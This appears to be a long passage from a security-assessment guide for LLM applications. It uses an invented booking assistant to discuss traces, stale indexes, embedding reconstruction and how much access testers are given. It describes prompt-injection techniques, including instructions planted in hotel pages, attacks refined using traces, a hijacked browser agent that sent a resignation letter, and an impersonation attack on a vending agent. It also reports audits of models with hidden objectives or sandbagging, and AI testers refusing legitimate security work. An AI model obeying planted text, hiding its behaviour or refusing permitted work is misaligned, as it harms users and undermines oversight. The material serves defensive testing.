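A deleted document can remain in the index or in a cache, which stores recent results for reuse. OWASP advises testers to delete, correct or restrict a source document and then check both. In the benchmark in *Beyond Similarity Search*, the index lagged behind a change by 3.54 milliseconds on average, but a company that updates its index every night can serve an old refund rule for most of a day.

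A cache can also give one customer a result stored for another. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes caches that look up stored results without checking which customer or session they belong to. Testers can look for this flaw from the outside by signing in as two customers and asking "When does my flight leave?" in the same words. A negative result is more reliable if the testers know the cache settings. For example, if entries expire after ten minutes and the second customer asks an hour later, the test will miss the flaw.

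An index may still contain deleted records after searches stop returning them. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) stored 5,000 records in ChromaDB, a widely used vector database, and deleted 500 of them with its normal delete command. Searches no longer returned the deleted records, but all 500 vectors were still in the index file on disk. The index type they tested in FAISS, another search library, has no delete function. They could not read the file format of a third system, Weaviate, but inferred from the database's growth after the deletion that the vectors remained.

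Testers need the database files or a backup to check for this. If a customer had asked the travel company to erase a complaint, the customer's search for it would return nothing whether or not the complaint's vector remained.

### Testing a stolen index

OWASP recommends a separate test that simulates a thief with a stolen database password or backup. Testers first check whether the database stores the passages' text beside the vectors, where the thief could read it directly. If the database holds only vectors, testers try to reconstruct the text from them.

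Chakraborttii and colleagues used a program called Vec2Text to reconstruct text from stolen embeddings. It guesses the text, computes the guess's embedding, and revises the wording to bring that embedding closer to the stolen one. From the embeddings of 98 deleted biographies, it recovered 25.5 per cent of people's names and 46.4 per cent of locations. Some of these could have been lucky guesses, so the researchers also tested 50 deleted records from another collection, with names and places that appeared in no remaining record. They recovered at least one such detail from nine of the 50 records.

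On real notes from intensive-care patients, the same program recovered almost nothing. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that the attack was weak, because the program had trouble with medical language even when the vectors were unprotected. Testers who fail to reconstruct a client's text should therefore try the method on known text of a similar kind. If it fails there too, they have learned nothing about whether the client's text can be recovered.

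Testers also need to know which embedding model the client uses. All the reconstruction attacks reviewed in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) require either access to that model or a set of leaked texts with their vectors. Withholding the model's name would make the test less realistic, since an attacker can often find it in a product's documentation.

How much the result matters depends on what is in the index. The travel company's baggage rules are already public, so a thief would gain little from them, but the staff guidance is confidential, and a leak of past customer emails would be worse. The company's use of a hosted database also limits the test. The company can probably export the current vectors for its testers, but only the database vendor can check whether deleted vectors remain on its disks and in its backups.

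## What logs, traces and evaluation records reveal

Testers can search the index to learn which passages could reach the model. A trace records which passages the model received during one request, and what the model and the tools did next. Testers often need a trace to tell whether an attack that appears to fail in the chat window actually failed.

### One request as a trace

A trace has one record for each step. The invented example below follows the customer whose Friday flight the airline cancelled. Most of its fields come from *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a set of common names for such records from the open-source project OpenTelemetry. The guardrail fields resemble those in a Microsoft software library.

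| Step | What the trace records |
|---|---|
| 1. Input guardrail | Target: customer's message. Decision: allow. Policy version: 14. Content modified: no |
| 2. Retrieval | Query: "refund, airline cancelled flight". Passages: refunds-07 (score 0.91), refunds-02 (0.84), hotel-311 (0.79) |
| 3. First model call | Model name, system prompt, tool schemas, three passages, customer's message. 2,310 tokens in, 38 out. Output: request to look up booking QX4T7M |
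| 4. Look up booking | Argument: QX4T7M. Result: customer 20418, Friday's flight, fare €240 |
| 5. Second model call | The earlier input plus the booking. 2,460 tokens in, 52 out. Output: request to refund €240 |
| 6. Issue refund | Arguments: QX4T7M, customer 20418, €240. Result: paid |
| 7. Third model call | The earlier input plus the confirmation. 2,540 tokens in, 121 out. Output: request to send an email |
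| 8. Send email | Arguments: customer's address, subject, body. Result: accepted for delivery |
| 9. Fourth model call | The earlier input plus the delivery notice. 2,700 tokens in, 46 out. Output: closing message |
| 10. Output guardrail | Target: closing message. Decision: allow. Content modified: no |

A tester with an ordinary customer account sees the customer's message, the closing message, the email and eventually the money, but not the guardrail decisions, the search query and scores, the assembled input, the tool arguments and results, or the token counts.

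The second step includes the passage hotel-311, which comes from a partner hotel's page. The passage reached the model during a refund request, even though the answer didn't mention hotels. A tester who wants to plant an instruction now knows that the model's input for a refund decision includes text the hotel can edit.

### Three errors that traces correct

In an invented example, testers sign in to a staging copy as Customer A and try 200 times to get a refund for Customer B's booking, resetting the booking after each attempt. The assistant announces a refund 12 times and refuses 188 times, but the traces show different results.

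| Assistant's reply | Refund paid | Attack reached the model, no refund | Attack never reached the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announces a refund | 5 | 7 | 0 | 12 |
| Refuses | 4 | 94 | 90 | 188 |
| Total | 9 | 101 | 90 | 200 |

**A reply can describe an action that never happened.** In seven attempts, the assistant replied that it had issued a refund, but the trace has no record of the refund tool running. Testers who trusted the reply would stop testing and report a payment flaw, and the client's engineers would look for a bug in refund code that never ran. Testers with the trace keep attacking the refund tool. They report the false confirmation as a separate finding, since a customer might rely on it.

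**The assistant refuses after the tool has run.** In four attempts the assistant said it couldn't refund the booking, although the tool had already issued the refund. The model may have requested the refund first and applied the rule about other people's bookings only when it wrote its answer. Or the output guardrail may have replaced the model's confirmation with a refusal. The trace shows which happened, because it contains both the model's last output and the guardrail's decision.

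The testers now count these attempts as successes and stop rewording an attack that already works. They also search for refund calls in the traces of all earlier attempts that ended in a refusal. OWASP advises testers to detect effects such as tool actions where they happen, which usually works better than scanning the model's output. Checking Customer B's account would also show the nine payments, but not where the other attempts stopped.

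**Some attacks never reach the model.** The input guardrail blocked the message in 90 of 200 attempts, so those attempts provide no evidence that the model can resist the attack. Nine of the 110 that got through led to a payment, a rate of 8.2 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent across all attempts. The next test should use wording that the filter misses, or a staging copy with the filter off.

Some guardrail software records its interventions in a way that makes them easy to spot. NVIDIA's toolkit sets a flag on a check's record when the check blocks a request. Microsoft has a separate field for modified content, which covers cases where the guardrail removes the sentence that carried the attack and then allows the message.

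The orchestration code can also drop text, for example by shortening a long document to fit the model's input. If the cut removed the planted instruction, rewording it won't help, so testers should move it closer to the start. Token counts can reveal the cut even if the trace doesn't contain the text. If testers planted a page of 6,000 tokens and the model call had only 2,500 tokens of input, the model can't have read the whole page.

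### Telling a near miss from a complete failure

Suppose testers want a hotel's page to make the assistant email a customer's booking details to an outside address. For the attack to succeed, the search has to return the page, the model has to look up the booking, and the email request has to contain the outside address. One attempt fails because the search never returns the page. In another, the model looks up the booking and writes the email, but addresses it to the customer. Both attempts may end with an ordinary answer about baggage in the chat window, even though the second came far closer to success.

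Traces can greatly reduce the number of attempts testers need. Suppose an attack has three parts, each with ten candidate wordings, of which only one works. Testers who learn only whether the whole attack succeeded may have to try all 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations. If a trace shows how far each attempt got, they can find the working wording for one part at a time, which takes at most 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 attempts.

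This assumes that the parts don't affect one another and that a wording works every time or never. Real attacks don't fit these assumptions neatly. In Yin and colleagues' shopping experiment, for instance, a blunt instruction could make the text rank lower in the search.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a system that uses execution traces to improve attacks. Atlas is a web browser with an AI agent that can read pages and act for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to train a language model to attack the agent. Before finalizing an attack, this model can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent against it and returns a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model uses the trace to revise the draft and try again.

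In one attack it found, a malicious email contained an instruction to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf.

According to OpenAI, the trace gives the attacker richer feedback than a pass or fail. It also gives the attacker an advantage over outsiders, because OpenAI doesn't disclose the agent's reasoning to external users. OpenAI doesn't quantify this advantage, and the attacker also benefited from its training and a lot of computing power. Kurakin and colleagues came closer to measuring it by comparing hidden and visible reasoning. The attacker did better when it could read the target's reasoning.

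OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) gives a fuller account of the company's automated attackers. It describes an attacker that can query its target a limited number of times. Sometimes the attacker sees everything the target did after reading the attack. It often also gets the log probabilities of the tokens the target wrote. These can reveal that an attack nearly worked even when the text doesn't show it, since a refusal the model only just chose is probably easier to overturn than one it was almost certain to give.

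Wallace and colleagues gave two attackers the same number of queries. One made independent attempts, while the other saw the result of each attempt before writing the next. The second attacker succeeded more often, and its lead grew with the number of queries. Feedback therefore helped, but the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of seeing the trace from the benefit of knowing whether the attack had worked.

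OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a shorter account of the same system, describes a test in which the attacker had only access that an ordinary client could give. The target was an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The attacker received a description of the agent and practised on a simulation, where it could see the agent's tool calls. It then attacked the real agent with a message that used false details to identify the sender as a trusted administrator. It achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

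This is a single case, and there was no second attacker working without the tool calls for comparison. But the travel company could also give its testers a staging copy and its traces, even though it rents its model.

### What companies record by default

A company's traces can lack the fields that testers need. OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out the content of requests unless a developer opts in, because that content is often sensitive and takes up a lot of storage.

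| What testers want to know | In the trace by default? |
|---|---|
| Which model answered | Yes |
| How many tokens the model read and wrote | Yes |
| Whether the refund tool ran | Yes, if the developers trace that tool |
| Which customer number and amount the call contained | No |
| What the tool returned | No |
| Which passages the search returned | No |
| What the model read and wrote | No |

The default fields are enough to detect a refund that the assistant announced but never issued, but they don't show whose booking was cancelled by a refund it did issue.

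For live systems with sensitive data, the conventions recommend storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the trace. Testers should ask for access to both the trace and the stored content. They should also ask what the company stores about retrieved passages, because the conventions specify only each passage's identifier and score. If the company has updated its index since the request, the identifier may now point to different text from what the model received.

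The conventions are still changing. Wang (2026), writing for the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. On 21 August, they were marked as in development and had no official release. According to a version history from the database vendor Greptime (2026), retrieval records were added in version 1.40, so applications built with older software may not have them.

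An edition from before the move covers model calls, retrieval and tools but has no operation for a guardrail check. Vendors have added their own fields. Google Cloud's *View Model Armor trace spans*, for example, describes separate guardrail records for requests and responses and warns that the field names may change.

Renamed fields can cause errors in an assessment. In a practitioner's article from October, *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*, Fngi (2026) points out that a dashboard that filters on a field's old name can lose data without an error message. A search for past refund calls may find nothing because an update renamed the field. Testers can guard against this by making a refund call themselves and checking that the search finds it.

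Model vendors are starting to supply some of these records. Anthropic released a public beta of trace export in OpenTelemetry's format in October, according to Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026).

### Missing logs as a finding

The refund handler examined earlier would cancel a stranger's trip if the model supplied that stranger's customer number. To learn whether anyone has exploited this, the travel company must compare the signed-in customer with the customer number in every past refund call. A trace with only the default fields shows that the refund tool ran but not which number it received. The company might reconstruct some cases by matching payment times with login times, but two customers may have been signed in at the same time.

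Testers should report this gap as a separate finding and describe the incident the company couldn't investigate. "Traces omit the refund tool's arguments, so the company can't tell which customers lost bookings" gives the client a clearer reason to act than "insufficient logging".

Gaps in logs and traces often come from a shortage of engineering time. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) lists what engineers have to do for each new AI framework, which is to find where to attach the recording code, match the framework's operations to the conventions, test the result and maintain it as the framework changes. The project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work.

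Records of tool calls are likely to have gaps. The conventions encourage developers to add records by hand wherever automatic recording misses a call, since application code often runs tools directly. The travel company wrote its own refund handler, so the refund, the most consequential step in the request, could go unrecorded.

Testers can measure how complete the traces are by sending 50 requests, each with a unique code, and asking the client for all 50 traces. They should include requests that cause a tool error or time out, since recording may stop when the request does. OWASP also wants them to verify that an agent under attack can't suppress or alter its own logs. For instance, an agent that can edit files should have no access to the folder that holds its traces.

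Logs also affect how serious other findings are. OWASP allows a company to accept the risk of a successful attack if the attack triggers an alert and the company can respond in time. A company with no record of tool calls would find it hard to justify accepting the refund flaw on those grounds.

### What traces leave out

Many companies keep only a sample of their traces. If the travel company keeps a random 5 per cent, there is about a 60 per cent chance that the sample will include none of an attacker's ten requests. If traces are selected when a request starts, the selection can't depend on whether the request ends in a refund. A company can instead select traces after requests finish and keep every one that includes a refund. During an assessment, it can also switch sampling off for the test accounts.

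Companies may shorten or edit the text before storing it, partly to remove personal data. A shortened record can make it look as if an attack never reached the model, because the end of the planted text is missing in both cases. Token counts can help tell the two apart. If the stored input has about 500 tokens but the count for that call is 2,500, text was removed from the record after the model read it. Traces from test accounts need less editing because their customers are invented.

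A trace may omit the model's reasoning entirely, because a client that rents a model can't share reasoning that the vendor withholds, as OpenAI does with Atlas. Version 1.41 of the conventions added a field for reasoning tokens, according to Greptime's history, so a trace might record that the model used 900 reasoning tokens before refusing a refund but include none of the text. Testers can still investigate the refusal by changing one part of the input, such as a retrieved passage, and repeating the request.

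### Using the client's evaluation record

The evaluation record contains what the client already knows about the application's failures. An extract from the travel company's record might look like this.

| Client's test | Configuration | Result | What the testers do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection, single messages in English | Previous model | 2 successes in 400 | Rerun on the current model, then try longer conversations and other languages |
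| Refund above €500 without approval | Current model, dummy refund tool | 0 in 150 | Repeat with the real handler on the staging copy |
| Invented staff codes | Current model, before the refund tool was added | 3 in 50, accepted as low risk | Check what staff status allows now |
| Instructions planted in hotel pages | None | Never tested | Start here |

According to the configuration column, the dummy tool in the second test had no approval check, so the test measured only whether the model requested a large refund. The client accepted the risk in the third row at a time when someone posing as staff could not yet obtain a refund through the assistant. OWASP advises companies to set aside attacks whose risk they accept and to return to them when circumstances change.

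Old test results can overstate or understate a system's current weaknesses. According to OpenAI, one type of attack, in which planted text imitates the model's own reasoning, succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. A client that has changed models may therefore still list a critical failure that has largely disappeared. The change may also have introduced new failures, since Wallace and colleagues found that attacks developed against one model did not always work on others.

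A record also reflects the skill of whoever wrote the tests. Human attackers succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 13 per cent of a set of scenarios from a 2025 competition, while GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent. A company that had only the human results would have thought most of those scenarios were safe. The grading can also be wrong. When Wallace and colleagues reran the human attacks on GPT-5.6, inspection showed that the only apparent success was a grading error. Testers should therefore ask for the original outputs and traces as well as the scores.

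The record can also narrow the testers' search. A team that starts from the client's 400 tests of the chat window may spend its time on variations of them and neglect the hotel pages, as the client did. To reduce this risk, testers can list the threats they consider important before opening the record, then prioritize those the client never tested. They can also have one person work without the record for the first few days. If that person breaks something the client had marked as passed, the client should recheck its other passes.

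## Measured differences between access levels

A client that withholds its evaluation record from one tester can compare that tester's findings with the others' to estimate the effect of access. The comparison means little unless all the testers attack the same application for the same amount of time and are about equally skilled. Few published comparisons meet all three conditions, and most concern ordinary software or standalone AI models rather than LLM applications.

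### Reading code and testing from the outside

*Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* (Finifter and Wagner, 2011) compared manual code review with black-box scanning on nine versions of a small website where members take a personality test and look for people to contact. Nine professional teams had each had 30 hours to build the site from the same specification. Finifter read the code of every version, and the automated scanner Burp Suite attacked the running sites without the code.

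The code review found 71 flaws and the scanner found 39, but both found only 19 of the same flaws. Of those 19, 18 were in a single version that had no protection against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another user's browser. In the other eight versions, the two methods found 58 flaws between them, only one of which both found.

Only the review found insecurely stored passwords, and it was also better at finding ways around logins and permission checks. The booking assistant's refund flaw belongs to this second group. The scanner found more places where a site inserted a visitor's text into a database query or sent it straight back in a page.

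The scanner also found 20 flaws that the reviewer missed despite having full access to the code. Eight were in framework code that the reviewer had not read. Another eight resembled flaws the reviewer had found elsewhere in the same version, so the reviewer knew what to look for but overlooked them.

The nine reviews covered about 21,000 lines of code in 26 hours and found an average of 2.7 flaws an hour. The two methods had the same targets but took different amounts of time. A person did the reviews with access to the code, while a program tested without it, so the results can't separate the effect of code access from the effect of using a human tester.

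*Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) also included people working without the code. The researchers applied four methods to OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system with nearly four million lines of code.

| Method | Uses the code? | Flaws found | More severe flaws | Found by no other method | Flaws per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
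| Manual tests planned in advance | No | 37 | 32 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Manual exploration | No | 185 | 165 | 157 | 2.22 |
| Automated attack tools | No | 23 | 17 | 13 | 0.55 |
| Automated code scanners | Yes | 823 | 142 | 822 | 1.17 |

The totals reflect very different amounts of work. For example, 62 students spent three hours each on manual exploration. The hourly rates are a fairer comparison because they come from student teams that used all four methods on the same system.

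How the testers worked mattered at least as much as whether they had the code. Automated scanners with access to the code found about twice as many flaws per hour as the automated method without it. But students exploring by hand without the code found nearly twice as many per hour as the code scanners, and 89 per cent of the flaws they found were in the more severe group, compared with 17 per cent for the code scanners.

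The code scanners had only one finding in common with the other three methods, an error page that revealed system details. A client that used only outside testing or only a code scan would have missed almost everything the other method found.

Nobody read the OpenMRS code by hand, because Elder and colleagues considered that infeasible for a system of its size. The study therefore didn't measure what a skilled person with the code could find. That matters for the booking assistant because its handlers and orchestration code might run to a few thousand lines, much closer in size to the websites Finifter reviewed.

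### The argument for deeper access to AI models

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case against relying on black-box tests of AI models. It argues that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter, so rare failures are easy to miss. The auditor also can't examine parts such as an input filter separately, and seeing a failure only from outside does little to help the developer find its cause.

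Auditors with access to the weights can use gradients to search for attacks. They can also study how the model represents a subject internally, or train it a little further to see whether a harmful ability the developer tried to remove comes back.

Casper and colleagues add a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for information about how a company built and deployed its system, including source code, documentation, deployment details and internal evaluation results. If a company rents its model from another provider, most of what it can share falls into this category, including the code that a white-box assessment of its application needs.

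Casper and colleagues review other people's research and don't run their own comparison. Some of their strongest evidence comes from image recognition, where gradient attacks work particularly well. They acknowledge that these attacks are harder to carry out on text, and that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with them.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a milder position, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It notes that black-box results have the advantage of showing how the system really behaves, and it leaves open when auditors need more. Google went further in 2021, when it lobbied the European Union over its AI law. It claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call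 this claim unsubstantiated.

Google's claim is hard to defend for the software around a model. In the earlier refund example, the cause was visible in the code but not from the chat window.

### Experiments with model auditors

In 2025 Anthropic tested auditors on a model it had trained to have a hidden objective of exploiting weaknesses in the way its training was scored. Four teams with different access investigated the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Four results from four different teams can't show how much their access contributed.

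In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute tested the same team of auditors at two levels of access. The auditors had to identify which of five models hid their abilities during tests. In the first phase, they could question the models and examine their internal activity, but not train them. They classified one of the five correctly after 160 person-hours. In the second phase, they could also train the models, and after 80 more person-hours they had classified two of the five correctly.

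The improvement was small and could be luck. The auditors also started the second phase with 160 hours' experience of the same models, so even a larger improvement would not have been due to access alone. Both scores were worse than the expected score from guessing.

AuditBench comes closest to a controlled experiment. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and trained them not to admit it. The auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could always chat with the audited model and in most configurations had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

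The agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with chat alone. The three best tools raised the success rate to between 51.6 and 58 per cent, and none of them used the model's internals. For each tool, a helper model wrote many varied prompts, ran them and returned the results. When the agent had to write the prompts for the same three techniques itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

Tools that read or changed the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the group of models that was easiest to audit, but reduced it by between three and four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. One internal tool helped the agent identify a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 with chat alone and 15 of 16 with each of two helper-model tools.

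The agent often failed to use the evidence it had. In one case, an internal tool pointed towards competitive programming problems, a strong clue that the model was cheating on coding tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A team that receives a month of the booking assistant's traces but has no good way to search them could similarly miss important evidence.

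These results count against the argument for deeper access, but two details of the set-up favoured the black-box tools. The token limit didn't include the output of the helper model, which did extra work for the best tools. The agent could also do things that a customer of the booking assistant can't, such as set the model's system prompt and, with one of the tools, write the beginning of the model's reply. A travel company's testers would need direct access to the rented model to set its system prompt, and the vendor might not allow them to write the beginning of a reply.

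Giving auditors more information can also change the results when their tools stay the same. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that a fixed set of black-box tests detected a model's hidden loyalty to a politician only when the auditors knew which politician to ask about, and seldom even then.

### Which conclusions apply to applications

Two papers from January 2026 argue for deeper access, mainly for companies that build the most advanced models. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time, which are often grouped together as "access". Outside evaluators sometimes get a week or less with a new model, although the European Union's code of practice for such models describes at least 20 working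 days as appropriate for most evaluations.

All three also matter for applications. Testers who receive the booking assistant's code on the last day of a two-week assessment nominally have white-box access but have little time to use it.

Charnock and colleagues also define three overall levels. The lowest combines black-box access to the model with minimal information, which includes the system prompt and a description of the system's tools and permissions. In an application assessment, this would count as grey box. A client that cites this framework to justify a "black-box" test would therefore still have to hand over the system prompt.

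*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades audits on four levels by how much confidence they justify. The top two levels aren't yet feasible. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels and check more for themselves at the higher ones. By the same reasoning, an engineer's assurance that the refund handler checks the customer's identity is weaker evidence than a hostile call that the handler rejects.

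Both papers argue for access but don't measure its effect. How much of their argument applies to an LLM application depends on what the auditors would use.

| Argument from model audits | What auditors need | Does it apply to an application with a rented model? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients reveal attacks that other searches miss | Weights | No |
| Further training can bring back a suppressed ability | Weights, or a training service from the vendor | Rarely |
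| Training data can explain a model's biases | Training data | Only for data the client used to adapt the model |
| Testing a filter separately shows what it contributes | The filter and its settings | Yes, for filters the client controls |
| Past test results help auditors choose new tests | The evaluation record | Yes |
| Code and documentation help trace a problem to its source | Code and documentation | Yes |

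The same distinction applies to AuditBench, whose disappointing results for white-box tools concern methods of reading a model's internal activity. None of its agents had a refund handler or a tool schema to read, so the study is not evidence against sharing them.

The evidence from ordinary software is more relevant to the last three rows of the table, because handlers and permission checks are ordinary code. The two software studies suggest that code readers and outside testers will find largely different flaws in them. Neither study included a language model, though, so they can't show how often a model would trigger the flaws that a code reader finds.

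### What AI testers change

AI testers can read code much faster than people, so white-box assessment takes less effort. Lack of time to read the code no longer rules out assessing a system as large as OpenMRS. Most of the effort now goes into checking the warnings.

*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) tested models both as code readers and as outside attackers. Two of the models came from the researchers' own company, SuperIntel, which gave the researchers an interest in showing that general-purpose models do badly.

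In the code-reading test, each model judged 150 short functions, about half of which contained a vulnerability. The six general-purpose models flagged 74 to 92 per cent of the vulnerable functions, but they also flagged 15 to 46 per cent of the safe ones.

Those false alarms would be a bigger problem in a real application, where most functions are safe. Suppose a system has 1,000 functions and ten are vulnerable. OpenAI's Codex 5.3, which had the lowest false-alarm rate of the six, would flag about eight of the ten, along with about 150 safe functions, so testers would have to check roughly 160 warnings to find eight flaws. With a staging copy, they could test the flagged functions to see which warnings are real.

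For the outside test, the researchers built five web applications with 118 known vulnerabilities. The attacker was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had user accounts on the applications but no access to their source code.

| What the agent had | Vulnerabilities found, of 118 |
|---|---|
| A general instruction to look for vulnerabilities | 17 |
| The same, with a browser and a tool for intercepting web traffic | 36 |
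| Those tools and a detailed procedure for each type of flaw | 83 |

These totals come from the paper's results for each application. In the first two rows they amount to 14 and 31 per cent, higher than the 4–8 and 10–19 per cent in the paper's abstract.

Without access to the code, agents found more than twice as many flaws when they followed a good procedure. This agrees with Elder and colleagues' finding that how testers work can matter as much as what they see. But the guided agents worked through a list of addresses from each application's API specification, which describes the requests it accepts. An outsider may not have that document, so this extra information could account for some of the improvement. Results also depended on the model. With the same procedures, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 48 vulnerabilities and raised 45 false alarms.

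The 92 per cent from the code-reading test and the 14 per cent from the outside test are not directly comparable, so they do not show that access to code makes AI testers six times better. The two tests used different targets and tasks. A code reader had to give a yes-or-no verdict on a function someone had already picked out, whereas an attacker had to find its own way around a whole application. Dahiya and colleagues plan to publish the five applications for use in both kinds of test, which would allow a direct comparison on ordinary web software.

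AI testers may also refuse legitimate security testing, as GPT-5.4 did in two or three of every five runs. The researchers couldn't complete their tests of two newer Anthropic models, Mythos and Claude Opus 4.8, because their requests were repeatedly blocked as a possible security risk. A client should therefore ask how many runs ended in a refusal before taking an AI tester's short list of findings as a sign that the application is secure. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the study, so its success rates are probably out of date.

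AI testers can start each run afresh, which is their most useful property for research on access. A person who has read an application's code can't go back to testing it as an outsider, but researchers can run the same agent a hundred times with the code and a hundred times without it. AuditBench used this approach for models, and it would work for applications too.

### A fair comparison on one LLM application

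None of these studies compared black-box, grey-box and white-box assessments of the same LLM application.

| Study | Difference in access | Same target? | Same time? | Same testers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finifter and Wagner | Source code | Yes | No | No, a person and a program |
| Elder and colleagues, hourly rates | Source code | Yes | Adjusted for time | Yes, student teams |
| Taylor and colleagues | Permission to train the models | Yes | No | Yes, but with more experience in the second phase |
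| Sheshadri and colleagues | Tools that use a model's internals | Yes | Nearly, apart from the helper model's work | Yes, one AI agent |
| Dahiya and colleagues | Source code | No | No | Partly |

Xie and colleagues' experiment on coding assistants, described earlier, comes closer to a controlled comparison of access levels for LLM applications, because it used the same attacking model and simulated assistants throughout. But it varied only what the attacker knew about the prompt and tested only one kind of attack.

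A fuller experiment could use a copy of the booking assistant with about 20 known flaws across its parts, such as the refund handler that accepts the customer number from the model without checking it, or an index that still has old permissions. The copy should also contain some sound controls that look suspicious, so that the researchers can count false alarms. If the researchers invent all the flaws themselves, they may choose ones that are easy to spot in code. Taking some from the company's repair history would reduce that risk.

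Testers at the lowest level would have only the chat window and two customer accounts. Each further level would add one kind of material, such as the system prompt, the tool schemas, the traces or the code. Researchers would randomly assign each tester to a single level, because the auditors in the sandbagging exercise carried their experience into the second phase. All testers would have the same number of hours, including reading time.

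Besides counting flaws, the researchers should record whether testers identified the correct cause, how far they traced each flaw and how many false alarms they raised. Whoever scores the reports shouldn't know which level of access each tester had, although this is hard to arrange when a report quotes the code.

If testers found a particular flaw 40 per cent of the time without the code and 60 per cent of the time with it, the experiment would need about 95 runs at each access level, or 190 in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Hiring 190 human teams would be impractical, but Dahiya and colleagues put the cost of a general-purpose AI tester at $15 to $30 per application, so 190 AI runs would cost roughly $3,000 to $6,000.

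The result would apply mainly to the agent that took part. The traces would look worthless if the agent never opened them. Similarly, AuditBench's agent got little from some of its tools. Testing a few human teams at the lowest and highest access levels could show whether people get more from the same material.

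## Why clients withhold material and how assessments become shallow

Atredis Partners, a security-testing firm, writes in *Use the Source, Luke* that its testers ask for source code in almost every software assessment and that clients often refuse. Even more often, clients reply that nobody has ever asked them for it.

### Reasons for withholding

Commercial secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold code than to withhold the system prompt, because outsiders can't normally extract the travel company's refund handler by chatting with the assistant. Some of Atredis Partners' clients also say that export rules or health-privacy law cover their code. *What's the point of application pen testing*, from the security-training organisation SANS, adds that the code may be the intellectual property of the client's own customers. A black-box test avoids these problems, and *From Transparency to Accountability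 and Back* lists this among the advantages of black-box testing.

The client may also fear a leak through the testing firm, which is an attractive target because it holds sensitive material from many companies. Ruiz writes in *The more access, the better* that some organisations cite distrust when they refuse code access. SANS argues that a company that can't trust testers with its code shouldn't let them try to break in. But the two risks differ, because the travel company can end an attack on its staging copy by closing the test accounts, whereas a copy of its code could stay on a tester's laptop for years.

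A thorough assessment also leaves a written record of what the company knew. Casper and colleagues point out that deeper access can expose flaws or poor risk management, which can damage the company's reputation and possibly make it legally liable. A company that learns of twenty flaws but can afford to fix only five may be in a more awkward position than one that never checked for them.

Traces contain whatever customers typed, which for a booking assistant might include passport numbers or a medical reason for cancelling. Customers gave those details to change a booking and did not expect a security firm to read them. *AI pentest scoping playbook*, a practitioner's guide by devansh, treats logs of sensitive queries as personal data. Removing the personal details from a month of traces could take longer than the assessment.

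Contracts with suppliers may force a client to withhold material. The travel company's agreements with its model vendor and payment firm could forbid it from sharing their documentation or letting outsiders attack their services. If the company broke such a term, it could lose a service its product runs on.

Atredis Partners thinks the biggest obstacle to sharing source code is the extra work. The client's security team often has no access to the code and must get it from the developers, then arrange a way for the testers to read it. Reactivating the two test accounts from last year is much easier.

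Some clients have no well-organized material to share. Tanto Security, another testing firm, observes that development teams rely on a lot of unwritten knowledge. The travel company might have three versions of its prompt and a diagram that predates the refund tool. An outdated diagram can lead testers to examine the wrong parts, so a client can reasonably prefer to give them none.

Developers have a less respectable reason to withhold material when their product must pass a security test before launch. They want it to pass, and SANS considers it natural for them to help the testers as little as possible. They can defend this as realism, since a real attacker wouldn't get help either. Other clients sincerely want to know what an outsider could do, and Tanto Security concedes that findings based on source code can be hard to justify to people who don't work in security.

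### From missing material to shallow results

Testers lose time when clients withhold material. For *Understanding Hackers' Work*, Happe and Cito (2023) interviewed 12 security testers, mainly from Central Europe, who described a typical penetration test as five to ten days' work for one or two people. The testers often had to guess how a system was supposed to behave. For example, they might not know whether the data returned by a request belonged to the current user or to someone else. They could ask the client, but they considered this slow and avoided it.

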